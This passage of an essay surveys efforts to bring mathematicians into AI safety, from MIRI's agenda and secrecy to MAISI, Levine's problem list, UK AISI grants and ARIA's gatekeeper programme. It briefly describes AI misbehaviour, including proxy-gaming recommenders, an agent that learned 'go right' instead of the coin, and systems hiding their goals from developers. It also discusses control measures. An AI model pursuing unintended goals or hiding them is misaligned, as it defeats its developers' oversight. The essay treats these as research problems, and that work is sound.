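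MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its researchers. If MIRI was right, their verdict was weak evidence about the quality of the research, but the funder could not think of a much better test. Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers, was the most favourable, which gives MIRI's explanation some support.

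The funder gave $500,000 because it was unsure of its own assessment, wanted some variety among safety researchers, and credited MIRI with drawing attention to alignment early. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* describes the next grant, which was $3.75 million over three years. By then, a highly regarded machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. The funder had also made other AI safety grants, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. It still doubted, on balance, that MIRI's research was valuable, but it had become more confident that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

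### Secrecy and a change of plan

MIRI was already moving towards machine learning. In July, its *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on learning systems, which was expected to take up about half of MIRI's research time. In 2017 MIRI began another project, which it has described only in outline. The researchers wanted a new basis for AI that people could understand from the start, unlike the usual ways of training neural networks. The work involved a lot of programming, and MIRI thought it could use ordinary good engineers as well as the unusual mathematicians it had needed before.

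MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) announced that most results would now stay private unless somebody made a case for releasing them. MIRI feared that its ideas might help others build more powerful AI, and its researchers found they thought more freely in private. It accepted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit, to get criticism from other scientists and to show donors what they were paying for.

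In the same update, MIRI acknowledges that machine-learning researchers did not use logical induction, and says it never meant them to. Its aim was "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. For instance, a student today can avoid the confusion about infinity that the best mathematicians of 1700 had. This is a sensible aim, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a group of researchers has become less confused, and MIRI's secrecy made it harder. GCHQ's mathematicians also worked in secret but had better feedback.

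Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* that the secret project had "largely failed". He did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They had also moved too slowly, given how soon he thought very powerful AI might arrive. His verdict did not cover agent foundations. MIRI had continued that work alongside the secret project and was still publishing new theory on it. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020.

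MIRI later turned to policy and public communication, returning to the outreach it had cut in 2013. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed the change, arguing that alignment research was unlikely to catch up unless AI development slowed down. The reader also wondered whether people hired for their technical skills could do the new work.

### Why the agenda stalled

Soares's complaint about time applies to MIRI's published theory as well as its secret project. By 2016 MIRI had a theorem about cooperation and a theory of uncertainty about mathematical claims, but both were far from anything an AI developer could use. Lack of time can fully explain this only if another 20 years of the same work would have produced something useful, and nobody knows whether it would.

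Others thought the theorists needed a working system to learn from. A reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the technology existed, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Steinhardt had advised MIRI to start from existing systems and work up to harder cases. The secret project is a partial test of this explanation, because its researchers wrote software to check their ideas and the project still failed. But they experimented with their own programs, from which they could learn little about the neural networks other people were building.

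In a 2026 online discussion among safety researchers about recruiting mathematicians, one participant argued that many of MIRI's problems were too hard or too poorly defined. A theory of what would happen if a program did something it will not do describes something that does not exist, so researchers must first decide what properties they want it to have. That decision is philosophical, and making the question exact may remove what made it relevant to AI. The FairBot theorem, for example, is exact only because it replaces an agent's decision with a search for a proof.

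Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, went further in the same discussion, saying that alignment was really more of a philosophical and conceptual problem. MIRI used to say that people might mistake it for a programming problem when it was more of a mathematics problem. Benson-Tilsen's view implies that MIRI's 2013 hope of turning the philosophy into mathematics was too optimistic.

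MIRI's supporters also disagreed about what the mathematics was for. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes four arguments for the work. The most modest was that it would teach safety researchers something useful. A second held that safe AI was impossible without deconfusion, and a third that it was impossible without a theory exact enough to build at least one safe AI system. The most ambitious called for a theory that could predict the behaviour of any AI system. Such a theory would have to cover neural networks, which a theory for building one safe system could ignore. As long as supporters switched between these aims, nobody could say what would count as success, and this seems to me at least as serious a problem as the lack of time.

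Another participant in the 2026 discussion asked whether the neat problems had ever won over anyone who would have dismissed the general arguments, or had led to obviously useful work. Benson-Tilsen doubted that anyone could direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter, though he said he might be deluded. The effect appears modest in MIRI's own figures. In 2013 it received 227 serious applications for its workshops and judged 60 of the applicants promising. Of these, 23 attended that year, about half of whom had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI. But many applicants may already have been worried about AI, so the figures don't show that the neat problems recruited them.

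David Manheim, who wrote the 2022 paper with Issa Rice, has defended mathematical safety work against the view that time is too short for it. He accepts that this work is unlikely to make AI safe within a few years, but argues that regulation might give researchers more time, and that methods good enough for human-level AI may fail for far more capable systems. He adds that many experiments on current systems investigate dangers that theorists identified first. This is probably the best evidence that the theory was useful, although it is stronger evidence for the early work of describing the problems than for the theorems.

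Manheim also thinks that funding theory takes little away from experiments, because money is less scarce than it was and people suited to the mathematics are often not suited to machine learning. The pivot penalty makes the second reason plausible. His claim that this research is among the safety approaches least likely to make AI more powerful is less convincing. MIRI kept its work secret partly because it feared the work would do just that, and a reader who largely agreed with Manheim had held back several ideas for more than a year for the same reason.

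## Institutes, grants and problem lists that now recruit mathematicians into AI safety

In 2013, MIRI was a small organisation trying largely alone to interest mathematicians in alignment. By late 2026, the recruiters included a Fields medallist and two British government agencies, and several companies building the most advanced AI systems were helping to fund the effort.

### The case for recruiting

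Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in July 2026 for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, which links geometry and number theory. He then announced that he would join OpenAI to work on safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that he thinks the best place for such work is inside a company that builds AI.

In the summary of his talk *AI Safety and Mathematics*, Tsimerman argues that even if people got policy and computer security right, it would be extremely hard to design a superintelligent system that reliably avoids catastrophe. He told Be Giant, for *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, that nobody yet has the right ideas, and that mathematicians are used to working without knowing the answer. He wants to learn how to work out from the numbers inside a trained network what it has learned and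 how it makes decisions. In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) adds that mathematics is critical to understanding a technology's foundations precisely and reproducibly.

Developers define what they want an AI system to do and choose a way to measure it, then train, test and release the system. Levine thinks the definitions and measures need mathematicians, along with philosophers and economists. For example, a company might want a program that recommends videos to benefit its users, but never define "benefit" and measure the time people spend watching. Videos that leave people angry or addicted can then score well. Levine also imagines a tool for proving inequalities that gives a correct proof of a weaker statement than its user intended. A proof checker would accept the proof, because the mistake is in the statement.

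### A semester near the AI companies

In September 2026 Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which he co-founded and where he is scientific director. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, to learn from and work with the people developing the most advanced models. The first full semester begins in January 2027. The initial $10 million comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the 2016 review of MIRI's work.

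MAISI is not part of a university or company, but it will hold seminars and working groups like a mathematics department. Visitors will start from existing theories of AI safety. To save time, they may publish in lecture notes or blogs without waiting for peer review. Tsimerman says the institute is not interested in credit and would be "thrilled to be scooped". Giving up credit is harder for visitors whose departments judge them by how many papers they publish than it is for a Fields medallist.

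A professor can spend a semester at MAISI without giving up a university post, as academics have long spent summers at the National Security Agency. The agency has its own ciphers to protect and can find out whether a method works, whereas MAISI has to persuade an AI company to try an idea. A semester is also short for producing new results, given the measured penalty for changing field, so what a visit produces depends largely on whether the visitor continues the work at home.

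Other programmes are shorter or longer. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, lasted six weeks in late 2025. MATS, which trains newcomers to safety research, offers 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and $6,400 a month, according to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* in Toronto advertises two-year postdoctoral posts in mathematics for AI safety. Two years is long enough to learn a subject and publish in it, but the postdoc will then need another job, and a mathematics department may not want to hire a safety researcher.

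### A problem list that AI models helped to write

Mathematicians can start work on Levine's list of open problems without moving or applying for anything. One night in July 2026, while Levine slept, Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of problems. He then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether they were open, precisely stated and plausibly relevant to safety. The problems that passed started a public repository, to which anyone can submit solutions or new problems. Mario Brčić runs a companion site that gives verdicts on solutions and collects computer-checked proofs. Contributors can learn whether a proof is correct, but not whether an AI developer has any use for it. Levine refers people who need money to outside funders.

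One of the problems concerns small networks that learn to complete a multiplication or addition table. In addition modulo 5, for example, 3 + 4 = 2. Researchers found that networks trained on such tables turn each number into a rotation and add the angles. If 1 stands for a fifth of a turn, or 72°, then 3 is 216° and 4 is 288°. They add up to 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, the angle for 2. The method also works if 1 stands for 144°, so two networks can give the same answers using different rotations.

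Mathematicians can extend this to any finite *group*, a set of actions that one can combine and undo, such as the six ways of reordering three cards. A *representation* assigns a matrix (a grid of numbers) to each action, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one action after the other. An *irreducible* representation does not split into smaller ones. The group of six reorderings has three. One assigns the number 1 to every reordering, which is no help. Another assigns 1 or −1, depending on whether the reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. The third treats the reorderings as rotations and reflections of a triangle and uses 2 × 2 matrices.

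A network can combine two reorderings by multiplying their matrices and scoring each of the six possible answers by how well it matches the product. The score is the sum of the diagonal entries after multiplying the product by the inverse of the answer's matrix. With the triangle representation, the correct answer scores 2, three wrong answers score 0 and the other two score −1. With the swap representation, the correct answer and two wrong ones all score 1, so the network needs the triangle representation to single out the correct answer. Adding the swap scores to the triangle scores still helps, because it raises the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer from 2 to 3.

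Larger groups offer more representations to learn, and networks of the same design learn different ones depending on the random numbers they start from. Levine asks for the probability of each outcome, given the network's width and how strongly training penalises large weights. Anyone with a suitable computer can test a proposed formula by training the same network many times and counting the results. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda have already published tables of what such networks learned.

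Levine considers this a safety problem because two networks can do equally well in training and behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on the method each has learned. A theory that predicts the method in a simple case would be a start, but a chatbot is vastly more complicated than a network that reorders cards. Although the problem has good feedback, it is hard to name a client who would act on the formula.

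Another of Levine's problems concerns FairBots, the programs from MIRI's work that cooperate when they can prove the other will. Levine asks how far two FairBots must search before they find the proof. Suppose the shortest proof that "if X is provable, then X is true" has k symbols. How many symbols might the shortest proof of X need? If the number grows slowly with k, real programs might be able to complete the search. Levine suggests starting with a table for pairs of very simple programs. Nobody can yet test the answer on a deployed AI system, because such systems do not choose their actions by searching for proofs about one another.

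The history of the problem also shows how mistakes can go unnoticed when there are no experiments to expose them. While checking the proof that Andrew Critch published in 2019, GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in it. Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions, and other researchers have checked a version of the theorem by computer. As with the encryption scheme OAEP, finding the gap took a close reading of the proof, this time by an AI model.

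### Grants for work at home

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, pays researchers to work on alignment at their current institutions. Its Alignment Project aims to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides these two challenges into questions for different disciplines, so that specialists can find the ones in their field. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists cryptography, computational complexity and game theory among the disciplines. AISI's staff translate problems for specialists, as German mathematicians planned to do in 1944, but the researchers AISI funds know where the questions came from. The agency admits that its questions are most detailed in areas where its own team and collaborators have worked. *The Alignment Project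 by UK AISI* gives the example of debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and awarded grants to 60 projects. Mathematicians competed with economists, cognitive scientists and others. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* says grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. The fund has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it. These companies could use the results, but their support does not commit them to doing so.

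Some of the projects should produce results that a company can check. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes a Canadian project by the statistician Bei Jiang on failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. It has $165,000 for one year and may get a second year. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million. A tester who tries 10,000 conversations has a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a company whose model holds ten million conversations a day can expect about ten failures daily. If Jiang's methods predict such a rate, the company can later compare the prediction with what happened.

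The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, employs its own researchers, who choose their own problems. MATS describes its aim as a systematic and theoretically grounded way to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour. Such an explanation could help estimate how often rare failures occur. Suppose a system fails only when two internal safeguards fail together, and each fails once in 1,000 cases. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail once in a million cases. If an explanation of the network shows that the same inputs defeat both, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. On a small network, researchers can check such an estimate by running the network millions of times. AI companies would be the natural clients, but they need a method that works on networks with billions of weights.

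### ARIA's change of direction

Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began with a more ambitious plan. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs to ensure that powerful AI does no harm. The main reason was that an advanced system might exploit situations beyond human experience, so ordinary testing would not be reliable enough. ARIA committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, which aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check what other AI systems do. ARIA hoped governments would agree to let powerful AI operate only through such gatekeepers.

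The programme revised that plan in May 2026, after Nora Ammann had taken over as director from David Dalrymple, who became an adviser. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that AI had advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. A theoretical strand uses category theory, a very abstract branch of algebra, to look for a common language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks.

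The programme now applies these tools mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA reports that the 2026 call for proposals also invited teams to test the security of systems by attacking them. The programme is therefore more likely to find clients than before, and it gets much better feedback. However, it is now partly addressing a different question. Proving that a phone's software is secure may stop an AI system from breaking into the phone, but it does not show that the AI system has the goals its developers intended.

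In August 2026 ARIA moved Mathematics for Safe AI into a wider research area, Trust Everything, Everywhere. The agency says the original aims continue in full and no active funding changed. Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027. Separately, ARIA has made 15 smaller grants of up to £500,000 each, some for mostly theoretical research. The recipients include Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of alignment based on learning, and Daniel Murfet, who uses algebraic geometry to study how networks learn.

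### Whether AI makes the recruits unnecessary

AI systems can now do much of the work for which mathematicians are famous. They disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 and solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and in October OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to other open problems. A funder might reasonably ask why it should spend a semester retraining a professor when it could give the alignment problems to a model. Schneier and Rafi wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. The September and October results make that claim a poor basis for recruiting mathematicians.

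AI models may still be less useful when a problem is not precisely stated. With a conjecture, a model has an exact statement to prove, and a proof checker can reject its mistakes. Somebody who wants to define a safe goal has no such statement or checker, and must judge whether the definition captures what people care about. The 2026 results in mathematics provide little evidence about whether AI can make that judgment.

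But recruiters would be unwise to rely on this difference for long. AI models have already drafted many of Levine's problems and judged whether they were plausibly relevant to safety. If a funder pays for mathematicians because AI lacks research judgment, that reason may no longer hold in a year or two.

People may be needed to check what theorems mean for longer than they are needed to prove them. Ammann expects that as AI systems prove more, the specifications and assumptions will need the most careful human checking. A funder that suspects an AI system has the wrong goals should not let that system decide what counts as safe. This argument supports recruiting mathematicians who are good at definitions, and perhaps fewer mathematicians than a long list of open problems suggests. It also makes Levine's list less appealing, because a mathematician may spend months on one of its precisely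 stated problems and a model may solve it first.

### Recruits who make AI more capable

AI companies also want mathematicians to help improve their models. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, the forum post that presents mathematicians' alarm as a chance to recruit, says leading researchers are joining OpenAI without spending five minutes thinking about the danger to human survival. Its author mainly wants to persuade colleagues not to take such jobs, and calls recruiting them to alignment "more of a stretch goal". In the discussion that followed, one participant wrote that mathematics had so far mostly made matters worse by helping companies build more capable AI.

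The same research can make AI both safer and more capable. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford have an Alignment Project grant to make training more predictable, so that developers can steer it towards safer results. They will also test whether a related technical change makes training faster and improves performance. A semester spent among AI companies could lead to a job offer as easily as to a safety project. But researchers who stay away from the companies may never learn which problems their staff face or get a result tested. Tsimerman's choice to work at OpenAI makes sense for that reason, but it also leaves him dependent on a company whose systems he is trying to make safe.

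### Questions that are not yet mathematical

MIRI found that many questions about AI safety were still too vague for a theorem, and Levine accepts that philosophers and others must help decide what AI ought to do. One of his problems shows how mathematicians can make a vague question precise, in this case whether a system that behaves well in training has learned the intended goal. In a well-known experiment, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went right. Levine reduces this to one dimension and asks how likely a small network is to learn "go right" instead of "go to the coin" if the coin is away from the right-hand end in a given share of the training games.

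Researchers can measure that probability, so the problem is now precise and testable. But the simplification leaves out most of what makes the original question worrying, such as a system that knows what its developers want and hides its own goals. MATS tells applicants for a project with Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, that suitability is roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. It warns that an excellent mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful. Recruiters who look mainly for strong mathematicians may therefore find people who can solve these problems but cannot tell which ones matter.

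### What mathematicians think

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* gives the best picture of potential recruits. Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff of MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. About 85 per cent were graduate students, and most worked in pure mathematics. Almost 70 per cent said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

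This does not mean that 70 per cent are available for AI safety. In the published comments, one person says they might move into the field if they were worried enough and convinced they could help. Another compares mathematicians who fear for their careers to a dinosaur worried that a meteor's shadow will spoil a trip to the beach. But others consider AI useless for original research, or refuse to use it on ethical grounds. The survey spread through email lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Its organisers warn against treating it as rigorous data. Nearly everyone replied before OpenAI released its 700 solutions, which may have changed many minds.

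Some senior mathematicians are alarmed too. In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society signed a letter urging the society to call the pace of AI development an emergency, and almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026). But signing a letter takes much less commitment than changing field.

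Universities could make it easier for mathematicians to move into AI safety. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and called for partnerships with AI companies and government to advance AI safety, among other aims. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) also recommends flexible leave for people who move between universities and other employers, and credit for formulating new questions as well as proving theorems. If departments adopted these recommendations, a mathematician could spend a year on a poorly defined safety problem and return with work that a hiring committee would count.
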